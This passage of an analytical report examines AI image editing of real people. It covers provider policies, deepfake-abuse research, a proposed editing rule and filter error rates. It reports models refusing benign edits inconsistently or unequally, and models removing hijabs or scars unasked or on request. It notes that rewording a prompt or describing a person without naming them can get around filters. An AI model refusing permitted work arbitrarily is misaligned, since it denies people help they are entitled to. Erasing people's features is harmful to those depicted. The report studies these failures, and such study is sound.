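The digital-rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and that the act already had a proper process for adding prohibitions. It also objects that European companies can still export systems that are illegal to sell at home. Vergnolle questions the need for new rules when the EU hasn't yet enforced the old ones against Grok. Enforcement is the more urgent task for a large platform like X, but it wouldn't have solved the problem of standalone apps.

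### Whether these laws reduce abuse

The best evidence on the effect of a law comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, the forum MrDeepfakes closed after losing a service provider. The researchers treated the two events as a single shock and examined what happened on the message board 4chan and two pornography forums, which they called Websites A and B.

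The study compares each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", which estimates what would have happened without the shock. The control is a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the shock. Any gap between the two after the shock is the estimated effect.

Activity did not fall. Website A's deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than its control, and Website B's AI section gained about 103 more. 4chan's adult request board averaged about 3,300 more posts than its control. In a review of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Most targets seemed to be private individuals.

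The researchers tested whether such gaps could be due to chance by repeating the analysis on sections that the shock shouldn't have affected. The deepfake section on Website A stood out more than any of the other 26, and the request board on 4chan stood out more than the other nine. With only ten boards to compare, the 4chan result could arise by chance one time in ten. Two other sections of Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no clear change.

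These results show that a new law and a major closure didn't suppress activity on these sites, but not that the law caused the increase. Some users probably moved from MrDeepfakes. Better AI tools could also have increased the number of fakes without affecting other pornography, and the synthetic control wouldn't remove that effect. On Website A, the increase began in March, before either event, around the time British platform rules took effect.

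We also can't tell from the study whether the 48-hour removal duty works, because the data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before the FTC began enforcing that duty, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were removing posts. So they measured the law's effect on people who had little reason to fear it yet.

European data are more recent but harder to interpret. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But the total includes broken links and search results for content that may never have existed. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were live on a site. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which placed a link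 to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait.

Shultz and colleagues conclude that EU rules aren't stopping the abuse. A single count can't show whether there would have been more abuse without those rules, but a removal duty fails when a gateway page contains only an official portrait and a link to a tool, because the politician has no fake image to report. The company behind the tool has the best opportunity to prevent the image, by refusing the edit. The AI Act's ban applies to that company, but the ban took effect only on 2 December 2026, so nobody can yet measure whether it works.

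## Writing the rule: what providers say now, and a rule built from the tests

The law leaves most ordinary edits to the provider, so how people may edit someone else's photo depends largely on the provider's written policy. Existing policies combine consent, harm and context, though none of them names the tests.

### Five policies, sorted by test

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and cover all the company's products. Grok's users must follow an acceptable use policy dated 14 August from SpaceXSI (2026), the name under which xAI now publishes its rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December, eight months before the company invited Gemini users to edit their photos. The entry for Meta describes its rules for posts on Facebook and Instagram, as the company explained them in a case its Oversight Board decided in June 2026.

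| Policy | Clauses based on consent | Clauses based on harm | Clauses that depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No intimate content without consent; no likeness without consent where it could "confuse authenticity" | No harassment, defamation or fraud; no sexualising or body-shaming of minors | Whether a picture could confuse anyone depends on who sees it |
| Google | No intimate imagery without consent; no use of personal data without the consent that the law requires | No pornography, harassment, insults or child sexual abuse; no impersonation meant to deceive | Possible exceptions for education, documentary, science and art |
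| SpaceXSI | Sexualised edits violate privacy or publicity rights, with no stated exception for people who agree | No defamation, fraud or sexualising of children; no fake records, evidence or endorsements | No "false light", which depends on what viewers will believe |
| Meta | Intimate imagery comes down if there is a sign that the person didn't agree | "Derogatory sexualized photoshop" comes down whatever the person wants | A private setting or a vengeful caption counts against a post |

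The companies agree most about children. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all ban sexual images of them, even with a parent's permission. None of the three policies has separate rules for public figures or a clause on where the photo came from. A manager who publishes a headshot that an employee supplied for a security pass would therefore break no rule specific to that misuse.

SpaceXSI's policy is the most useful of the three for Request G, the actor with the candle, because it forbids fabricated endorsements, which the other two don't mention. Its ban on fake records would also cover Request F, the mugshot of Alan Pettifer, and its ban on fake evidence might cover erasing a witness from a photo of an accident.

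Taken literally, Google's ban on "the insulting of others" would forbid the clown costume in D. Google can make an exception for art, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm, which is the harm test. But a satirist can't tell from this whether Gemini will draw the picture. One of Google's help pages, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, adds to the confusion by giving "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse. That wording would forbid the couple in A to remove the stranger from their wedding photo, although the policy itself requires only the consent that the law demands.

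OpenAI's rules also vary by medium. Its *Service terms* require a business that creates synthetic voices from text prompts to get a person's express consent to reproduce their voice, and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. For a face, the usage policy requires consent only if the result might pass as authentic.

memacta, a small image service, relies almost entirely on consent. Its customers train a model on photos of one person and then generate new pictures of that person. Its *AI Likeness & Consent Policy* requires written, documented and revocable consent from any adult other than the customer, including politicians and celebrities, even for a stylised picture. This is much clearer than Google's policy, and it rules out the clown costume. memacta can apply such a strict rule with little difficulty because its customers mostly need pictures of people they can ask. The rule would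 be harder to impose on the users of a general-purpose editor.

### OpenAI's change on public figures

When OpenAI launched image generation with GPT-4o in March 2025, it let users depict public figures unless the person opted out. That week, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, published the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm.

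Jang mainly argued for humility, because employees of an AI company can't foresee what people will want to make, and in her view they shouldn't decide what people may create. Broad restrictions feel safest to the people who write them, who rarely notice the jokes and useful pictures that never get made. Jang also thought some refusals were insulting. The model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive.

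Jang wanted a policy on public figures that applied equally regardless of status. OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it created a list open to anyone the model could depict.

An opt-out list avoids that judgement, but it helps some people more than others. A film star's agent can fill in the form, but a town councillor may never hear of it. BGR, a technology news site, asked where the list was and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before the launch. One of Jang's readers asked about opt-outs for "normal" people. By July 2025 OpenAI's image guidance linked to a form, but only for public figures.

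The same guidance required explicit consent to edit a photo of any real person. Together, the two rules treated D strangely. A user could get a picture of a head of government in a clown costume by typing a description, unless the leader had opted out, but needed the leader's explicit consent to add the same costume to an uploaded photo. Uploads can show private people whom the model doesn't know, which is a reason to be stricter about them, but that reason doesn't apply to a head of government.

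The current usage policy mentions neither public figures nor an opt-out. Its likeness clause covers everyone and applies when a picture could pass as authentic, so a cartoon of the politician is acceptable but a realistic fake needs his consent. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also says that convincing political deepfakes of real people violate OpenAI's policies. The usage policy also bans political campaigning, so even the cartoon could be prohibited if it were requested for a campaign.

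OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attention to the people affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. With this value, the Spec comes closer to contextual integrity than any clause in the usage policy does.

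However, a new subsection called "consider context carefully" uses "context" in a different sense. It explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. In contextual integrity, a photo's context is the setting it came from, and the norms of that setting also protect someone who has never used ChatGPT. In C, the swimwear edit, a model could learn a great deal about the requester and nothing about what his acquaintance expected when she posted her picture.

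OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. An instruction to follow social norms especially needs difficult examples, because people who agree that norms matter can still disagree about what the norms are.

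### The Oversight Board and a sexualised impersonation

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts and can overrule them. On 23 June 2026 it decided a case about an eight-second video of a woman who was not a public figure. An Instagram user had posted the video, which was apparently AI-generated, in September 2025. It showed the woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's software flagged the post the next day and two users reported it, but no employee looked at it. One of those users said the woman was a friend who hadn't consented and had already closed her account.

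After the Board selected the case, Meta restricted the video to adults and left it up. The company's policy on intimate imagery applies only when a picture is non-commercial and was made in a private setting, the person in it is at least nearly nude, and there is a sign that the person didn't agree to its being shared. Meta said that nothing showed the woman was "a real person", because she hadn't reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have removed it. The friend's report didn't count, since Meta doesn't generally accept reports from third parties whose authority it can't verify.

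The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It reasoned that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default" and recommended that Meta treat sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that consent is missing. It also wanted users to be able to name friends or relatives who could report on their behalf. The Board rejected the milder remedy of restricting the video to adults because that would leave it in circulation. It also rejected labelling the video as AI-generated because the harm comes from people sharing and watching it, whether or not they think it's real.

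Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on 22 September, accepts the order but says the proposed sign of missing consent is not "operationally feasible". Meta points out that people sometimes share AI images of themselves wearing little clothing, and it doesn't want to remove those. It is still assessing whether users could choose people to report on their behalf, which would require verifying that those people had permission.

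Meta is right that the use of AI doesn't prove a lack of consent, but the Board had asked for something narrower, in which moderators would also look at captions, comments and reports. The main difficulty is that the Board defines sexualised impersonation as using a likeness without consent, so a moderator has to suspect that consent is missing before the new sign can apply.

An image provider can apply the Board's default more easily than Instagram can. Instagram receives a finished video and may not know whether the woman in it exists. The provider receives the original photo, so it usually knows that the edit concerns a real person, and it can refuse before anyone sees the result. If it wrongly refuses somebody who did consent, that person goes without a picture, but if it wrongly agrees, the person in the photo may never regain control of the result.

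The Board thought a definition based on nudity wasn't enough. Experts told it that in some conservative communities, a fake picture of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence, and it concluded that platforms should judge harm in its local context. It therefore wanted a firm default for sexual images and attention to context for everything else. A rule about editing could reasonably make the same division.

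### Where the three tests disagree

The table applies each test to the seven requests, using only what a provider would normally know.

| Request | Contextual integrity | Consent | Harm | Why the tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remove the stranger from a wedding photo | Allow | Refuse, if consent must be express | Allow | Couples routinely tidy such photos, but nobody can ask the man |
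| B: tidy an employee's headshot | Allow light retouching | Unclear | Allow | The employee supplied the photo but may not have agreed to the changes |
| C: put an acquaintance in swimwear | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | They disagree only if nobody else will ever see the picture, when the harm test has little to object to |
| D: put a head of government in a clown costume | Allow, if viewers can see the joke | Refuse | Allow, if viewers can see the joke | Satire is useful partly because its targets don't control it |
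| E: restore a grandmother's portrait and add a smile | Allow the restoration; the smile is unclear | Allow the restoration; nobody can agree to the smile | Allow both | The smile comforts the family, but no settled norm or permission covers it |
| F: make a mugshot of a neighbour | Refuse, unless the viewers know it is a joke | Refuse | Refuse | They disagree about an obvious birthday joke, which does little harm but still lacks his permission |
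| G: show an actor holding a shop's candle | Refuse without a licence | Refuse without a licence | Unclear | The picture flatters her, so the harm is mostly a lost fee and a false endorsement |

The consent test causes most of the disagreement. It rules out A and D, which the other tests allow, and gives no satisfactory answer about the smile in E. The harm test is the least reliable guide to G, because it lets a shop argue that its sales matter more than a fee that means little to the actor. Contextual integrity gives a sensible answer to most of the requests, but the answer often depends on the audience, which the provider can't see.

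### A rule in four steps

A combined rule can use each test where it works best. The provider follows the steps in order and stops at the first one that settles the request.

1. **Fixed prohibitions.** Refuse to sexualise a child, to make a nude or sexual picture of a real adult, or to make any picture that the requester says is for fraud, threats or harassment.
2. **Edits that fit the setting.** Carry out the edit if its subject, audience and purpose match what people in the photo's original setting would expect, and nothing in the request suggests otherwise.
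3. **Edits that need permission.** Before putting somebody in more revealing clothes or using them to sell something, require evidence that they agreed.
4. **Edits to weigh.** For everything else, compare the damage from a plausible bad use with the benefit, and look for a version that keeps most of the benefit.

The prohibitions come first because the provider can apply them without knowing the requester's relationship to the depicted person. The second prohibition also stops adults who would welcome a sexual picture of themselves from making one. A general-purpose editor can't reliably identify those people, but a specialist service that enrols and verifies every person it depicts could move such pictures to step 3. The prohibitions apply to the combined effect of all the edits in a conversation.

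Step 2 allows A, the restoration in E and light retouching in B. It has to come before the permission requirement, which would block A. In practice the model assumes something about the setting, for example that a request for "our website" comes from a firm that publishes staff portraits. That is acceptable when a wrong assumption would do little harm. The swimwear edit doesn't pass, because people at a party don't expect an acquaintance to digitally undress them.

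C and G reach step 3. Permission comes before weighing so that a requester can't argue that his enjoyment or profit makes up for missing consent. The evidence of permission should suit the stakes. A ticked box, such as the one OpenAI used for family photos in Sora, isn't enough for C. A woman who wants to see herself in swimwear could use a selfie check to prove that the photo is of her. Google already uses one, with a test that the person is physically present, when people complain that someone used its tools to generate or alter their likeness. It could offer a similar check before an edit, although some users would rather go without the picture than hand over a face scan. For G, the shop could upload its contract with the actor.

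That leaves D, F and the smile in E for step 4. The smile is acceptable for private viewing because the grandchild gains a lot and the other relatives lose little. The clown costume is acceptable if viewers can tell it is satire. The mugshot isn't acceptable as requested, because the possible damage far outweighs the amusement.

### Answers between yes and no

A provider can often avoid refusing a request by changing what it makes. Mowshowitz notes that this is the preferred approach in the new Model Spec, under which the model should ask for clarification where necessary or offer a safer alternative.

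A question helps when an honest requester might give an answer that changes the decision. In E, the model could ask whether the grandchild plans to publish the animation and, if so, suggest speaking to the other relatives first. In C, a question achieves nothing, because the requester gains by lying and the model can't check. Unnecessary questions would annoy people who only want to brighten a photo, so the model should ask them only for requests that reach steps 3 and 4.

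The model can make a narrower edit without extra information. When the manager in B types "tidy this up", the model can clean up the background, the lighting and any stray hairs, and leave the shape of the face and the colour of the skin alone. If the manager wants more, they have to ask for it explicitly, which gives the model a clearer request to judge. In G, the model could show an invented woman holding the candle. The shop would still get an advertisement, but it wouldn't benefit from the actor's fame, which it hadn't paid for.

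Making the result visibly unrealistic works when the danger is that somebody will believe the picture. The model can draw the politician in D as a caricature, and the joke on Pettifer's board can make his mugshot harmless. Unrealism doesn't help with humiliation or sexual content. A naked cartoon of the woman in C would still be recognisably her, and her acquaintance could send it round the office.

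A provenance label records how a picture was made. OpenAI attaches two kinds to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. The first is metadata in the standard C2PA format, which other software can read to learn where the file came from. The second is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the image itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. OpenAI describes the two as complementary and says there is no single solution.

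Labels work only if somebody checks them. Meta told the Oversight Board that when the video of the woman appeared, it wasn't detecting C2PA metadata in videos at scale, and the user who posted the video hadn't disclosed the use of AI, so Instagram showed no label. SpaceXSI forbids users to remove watermarks, but people who plan to deceive an employer are unlikely to obey its terms of service. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, says that watermarks cover only the commercial models whose makers choose to use them.

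Being able to trace a picture still helps after something has gone wrong. Google's complaint form accepts a picture only if an automated system finds that Google's AI may have made it. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the responsible user's account. Pettifer could therefore have a remedy even if his employer never noticed a label. The grandmother in E couldn't pass the selfie check, and a child couldn't use the form because it is open only to adults. Getting the picture removed requires a separate request.

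Adding a provenance label to every realistic edit is therefore sensible, but the label is a poor reason to permit an edit. If the model should refuse to make the mugshot without a label, adding invisible metadata doesn't make it acceptable.

### What the rule costs in clarity

Under the combined rule, two people can request the same edit and get different answers depending on where they say the photo will go. The manager who mentions the website gets a tidied headshot, and one who mentions a group chat with friends doesn't. Both answers are defensible, but neither manager could have predicted them from a published list, and the one who was refused will soon learn to say the photo is for the website.

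The Oversight Board judges Meta's rules partly by a standard from human rights law. A rule should be clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and it should guide those who enforce it rather than leave them to their own discretion. Step 2 does badly by this standard. Moderators in Manila and Dublin could easily disagree about "what people in the photo's original setting would expect", and an image model will have learned expectations that they can't inspect.

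This uncertainty also discourages people who want to comply. In *Content policy clarification*, a post on Google's developer forum, Julie asked whether a business could turn photos of children into illustrations for a printed product, with the parents' consent. The illustrations wouldn't be realistic or sexual, and Julie wanted written confirmation before building the service. The reply was that Google doesn't approve individual uses. Under the combined rule, the illustrations would probably pass at step 2, because families have long bought pictures of their children. But that is still too uncertain a basis for starting a company, so a careful developer may give up while a careless one goes ahead.

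Jang's objection applies here too. A provider that decides which edits suit a wedding or a workplace is judging how other people should behave, often in countries its staff have never visited. Published examples would help if they included difficult cases. A provider could publish its answers to requests like A to G and state which fact would change each answer. It could also let people appeal, so that it would notice repeated mistakes about a particular setting.

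### The case for a short list of bans

A provider could instead ban a few things and allow everything else. The list might be:

- sexual pictures of children;
- pictures that make a recognisable person nude, sexualised or more scantily dressed;
- realistic fake records, evidence or endorsements;
- pictures that the requester says are for fraud, threats or harassment.

Users could read this rule in ten seconds and mostly know what it allows. The provider wouldn't have to guess who will see the picture, and a requester would gain little by inventing a story. Outsiders could test whether the model followed the rule. The second ban would also stop most of the abuse that researchers found on Grok, without affecting the great majority of users. xAI's announcement of its own restriction after the scandal was just as short, and named "revealing clothing such as bikinis", as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks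 Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

Integrity Institute wants providers to require explicit consent for every generated likeness, including those of public figures. It argues that hard cases don't justify having no clear default. That reasoning is sound, but it supports any clear default, not just this one. A short list of bans is as clear as a universal consent rule, and it doesn't stop anyone from mocking a head of government.

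The short list would allow A, B, D and E and refuse C, F and G. The combined rule gives almost the same answers but takes far more work to apply. Anyone who prefers the combined rule therefore has to show that the differences matter.

Some of them do. Under the short list, a model could slim the employee's face and lighten their skin, because no ban covers it. It could remove the hijab from a woman who always wears one in public, unless the provider had defined that as undressing. It would refuse the shop's request even if the actor had signed a contract, unless the ban covered only false endorsements. With that narrower ban, the provider would still have to check for permission. Bans also need more interpretation than they seem to. A running kit is more revealing than a suit, so a provider has to decide whether an amateur athlete's friend may swap one for the other.

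For a general-purpose editor, the short list is the better rule to publish and enforce strictly, because the provider knows little about each photo. The provider can then use contextual judgement mainly to shape the edit, for example by leaving the employee's skin colour alone, and occasionally to refuse something the list missed. Users would lose some predictability only in those refusals. The provider of a tool built for one setting, such as staff portraits, can rely on context much more. It can write workplace norms into its rules and show them to both the employee and the manager.

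## Enforcing the rule and measuring refusals

A provider that adopts a short list of bans still needs software to apply it, usually within seconds. That software can mistakenly carry out an edit the rule forbids or refuse one it allows. Providers publish some figures on forbidden pictures that get through, but very little on over-refusal.

### Four checks on one edit

OpenAI describes its checks in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) lists checks on the prompt, the uploaded photo and the finished picture. The September card for Images 2.5 adds a check of the photo and prompt together for malicious edits. If any check finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

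| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | The words "police mugshot" in Request F | A harmless-sounding instruction applied to a sensitive photo |
| Photo alone | An upload that shows nudity | A harmful instruction applied to an ordinary photo |
| Photo and prompt together | "Put her in swimwear" applied to a party photo, as in Request C | Whether the woman agreed |
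| Finished picture | Nudity that the prompt didn't mention | Who will see the picture |

The combined check comes closest to contextual integrity because it can treat the same instruction differently depending on the photo. But it still has no information about the recipient, and the verdict on the headshot in Request B depended on who that was.

Each extra check may also block some harmless edits. If each of the four checks wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable edits, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%, of acceptable edits.

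### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. In standard mode, the model generated 3,112 images. An automated grader scored each one ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of those its filters would have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

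| Which check caught the violating image | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both the prompt check and the image check | 469 | 173 |
| Image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| All violating images | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |

Violating images that the filters missed made up 0.87% of all images generated in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The filters missed a larger share of the violating images in thinking mode (12.5%, compared with 3.9% in standard mode), but thinking mode produced far fewer of them because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture.

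The card for Images 2.5 gives percentages but not the number of prompts. The stronger of its two models, Sunburst, would have shown users an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts, and the faster one, Flare, for 1.41%. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the new models let through fewer unsafe images. The 1.64% also isn't comparable with the 0.87% from April, because OpenAI had changed how it measured the outcome.

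OpenAI wrote the prompts to defeat its own filters, so these rates don't mean that one in a hundred ordinary pictures is unsafe. Readers can also learn little from them about edits of real people, because the 2.5 card puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the model and requests based on images. Sunburst showed unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts in this category and Flare for 1.53%, but a reader can't tell which of these failures involved real people.

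Neither card reports over-refusal. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 images, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of those its filters would have blocked. Its "safe output" score counts a harmless image as a success whether or not the user would have received it, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

Researchers can already measure this error, at least for pictures made from text. *SafeEditor* (2025), a paper on repairing unsafe pictures instead of blocking them, used the OVERT test set, which contains 4,600 prompts that seem harmful but aren't and 1,785 that are unsafe.

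### How often models refuse harmless edits

Yang, Wu and colleagues measured both errors in photo editors in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026). They collected 660 images, half of which contained unsafe content such as violence or hate, and paired each image with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the image quality. Three asked the model to obscure or anonymise sensitive content, and three asked it to make the picture more harmful or help spread it.

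Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image blocked 87.1% of the harmful edits and 14.0% of the benign ones. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6% and 11.5%. The benign edits included neutral changes to safe images and all requests to obscure or anonymise. When the image was unsafe, each model blocked about a fifth of the requests to hide the unsafe part. A filter triggered by the photo regardless of the edit's purpose can therefore prevent people from making a picture less harmful.

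Many of the safe images had themes close to a risk category, which probably made the filters more likely to block them. On a separate set of everyday photos, Gemini blocked only 3.6% of benign edits.

The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the photo. Gemini allowed 13.1% of harmful instructions on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones. OpenAI's model refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although a text filter had rated both as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to keywords such as "inappropriate". If so, a requester could avoid a refusal by choosing different words, and an honest user might trigger one by accident. The benchmark doesn't cover consent, because it classifies photos by what they show and not by whose they are.

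### Unstable and unequal refusals

A model can also give different answers to the same request. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked the same two models to change 1,002 AI-generated faces so that the person looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and also gay or straight. The faces came from three datasets, with 2,672 requests for each.

OpenAI's model refused between 16.6% and 29.9% of the requests, depending on the dataset, while Gemini refused at most 0.1%. These figures count requests that a model still refused after five tries, so somebody who asked only once would probably have been refused more often. When Datta and colleagues repeated a request to OpenAI's model under identical conditions, it sometimes complied and sometimes didn't. It refused requests for "gay" more often than for "straight", and requests for Asian and Hispanic more often than for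 Black or White.

We can't call all of these refusals mistakes without deciding what the rule should allow. An edit that makes an acquaintance "look gay" might be part of a bullying campaign, and the edited pictures relied on stereotypes. Classifiers trained on them could distinguish "gay" from "straight" versions with 83% to 88% accuracy, even though both versions in each pair were made from the same face. But a refusal that depends on chance is a fault under any rule, because it frustrates honest users and lets abusers succeed by asking again.

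The researchers also asked both models for faces that looked as if the person did or didn't have a criminal record, and the models complied with more than 97% of these requests. One of the two prompts told the models not to make a mugshot, so this isn't a direct test of F. Still, the result suggests that the models' filters were not very sensitive to false implications of crime.

### Famous names and faces

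Filters for famous people vary widely between companies. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen text-to-image models in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or fictional character. Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1% of all prompts, and three models that the researchers ran on their own computers refused none.

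A model with a low refusal rate may still fail to produce the person's likeness. In one set of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the models refused 7 and produced a recognisable likeness in 19, according to an automated detector. In the other 30, they returned a picture, but the detector didn't recognise him. Either the models couldn't draw him or the detector missed him. In a separate test, the detector was right only 68% of the time.

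People can easily get around filters that look for names, even without uploading a photo. On average, the models refused only 7% to 8% of prompts that described a celebrity, character or logo without naming it.

A filter for famous faces can also block an edit that protects the person, as it did with the September 2026 request to make Taylor Swift unidentifiable in the *VisualErase* test. The service produced a picture but blocked it at the output check. When the researchers reworded the request to say they wanted to de-identify a face, the service rejected it at the input check, under a category for public figures. Both the combined rule and the short list of bans would allow this edit.

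### Results that date quickly

Google's editor refused far less often than OpenAI's in the study of synthetic faces, but the companies' newer models showed the opposite pattern on a different task. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for three pictures of each of 1,831 briefly described scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the missing images were for prompts related to race, religion or profession, even though these prompts did not specify the person's identity.

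| Study | Type of request | Google model: no image | OpenAI model: no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Harmful edits | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Benign edits | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| Datta and colleagues | Changing a face's apparent ethnicity and sexual orientation | 0% to 0.1% | 16.6% to 29.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | Ordinary scenes described in text | 21.2% | 0.3% |

The rows show that a company's refusal rate on one kind of request poorly predicts its rate on another. They don't show that Google became stricter or OpenAI more permissive, because they differ in both task and model version.

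Most of the models in these studies are also out of date. OpenAI followed gpt-image-1-mini with GPT Image 2 in April 2026, then released Sunburst and Flare on 8 September (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). Google has followed gemini-2.5-flash-image, the original Nano Banana, with Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana 2 Lite, all of which Wu and colleagues cite. None of the studies in the table covers Images 2.5, so they can't show whether its combined check has reduced either kind of error.

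### Mistakes that no refusal count records

When Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama prompts like those it had used to test Grok, all three declined. ChatGPT explained that editing someone's clothing or appearance without consent violated privacy guidelines, but it didn't apply that principle consistently.

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the hijab from an AI-generated woman on request (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), both chatbots refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab changed a head covering. Gemini first refused to remove the hijab without consent, but showed the woman's hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look.

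A refusal count would show the removed hijab as a normal, completed edit. The filters seem to have used exposed skin as a proxy for harm, which fails in the Integrity Institute's hijab example.

Models can make the same change when nobody requests it. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reports uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with invented hair. The letter gives few details of the method, but the result matters for the manager in B, who might receive such a picture after asking only for a tidier headshot.

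In a related test, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photos of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, with the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences while leaving clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused, although Claude doesn't edit images anyway. Gemini refused to edit a second photo, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

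A few photos can't show how often this happens, but they show that an AI model can follow an instruction exactly and still do something objectionable. The instruction implies that a face with a scar isn't normal, and the three tools acted on that implication. It would be better to ask what the requester wants to change. If the person in the photo wants a scar removed, the model can remove it without treating it as a defect.

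The same article describes Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition. A workplace newsletter published a photo of her in which AI had smoothed her skin and removed the redness and hard skin from her hands. "I don't know who that person is," she remembered thinking. The newsletter's makers had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images. Canva, the design company involved, said it didn't retouch photos automatically and was investigating. A filter for nudity, violence or forbidden words would not have flagged the picture.

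### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even a very accurate filter can wrongly block more edits than it correctly blocks if violations are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose users request a million edits, 1% of which violate the rule. If the provider's filter catches 99% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other edits, it correctly blocks 9,900 edits and wrongly blocks 19,800.

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
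|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that violate the rule | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable edits | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,700 | 970,300 | 1,000,000 |

Two thirds of the 29,700 refusals, or 19,800, are mistaken. The filter correctly classifies at least 98% of both acceptable edits and violations, but there are 99 acceptable edits for every violation, so a small error rate on acceptable edits produces many mistaken refusals.

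In general, if *v* is the share of edits that violate the rule, *c* the share of violations that the filters catch, and *f* the share of acceptable edits that they wrongly block, the mistaken share of refusals is:

*M* = (1 − *v*)*f* / [(1 − *v*)*f* + *vc*]

The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on *v*, the share of edits that violate the rule. If *v* were 3%, roughly the share of confirmed abuse in the Delft study of Grok, about 40% of refusals would be mistaken. If *v* were 0.1%, 95% would be. A provider can't calculate the share of mistaken refusals from adversarial tests like OpenAI's, because almost every prompt in those tests is an attempted violation.

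Yang and colleagues measured worse error rates than those in the example. Gemini caught 87.1% of harmful edits and wrongly blocked 3.6% of benign edits to everyday photos. If 1% of requests were violations, about four fifths of its refusals would be mistaken. This is only an illustration, since the benchmark's instructions may not resemble what people ask for.

Overall accuracy is a misleading alternative. The filters in the example decide correctly on 98% of all edits, but a provider with no filters would be right on 99%, because 99% of the edits are acceptable.

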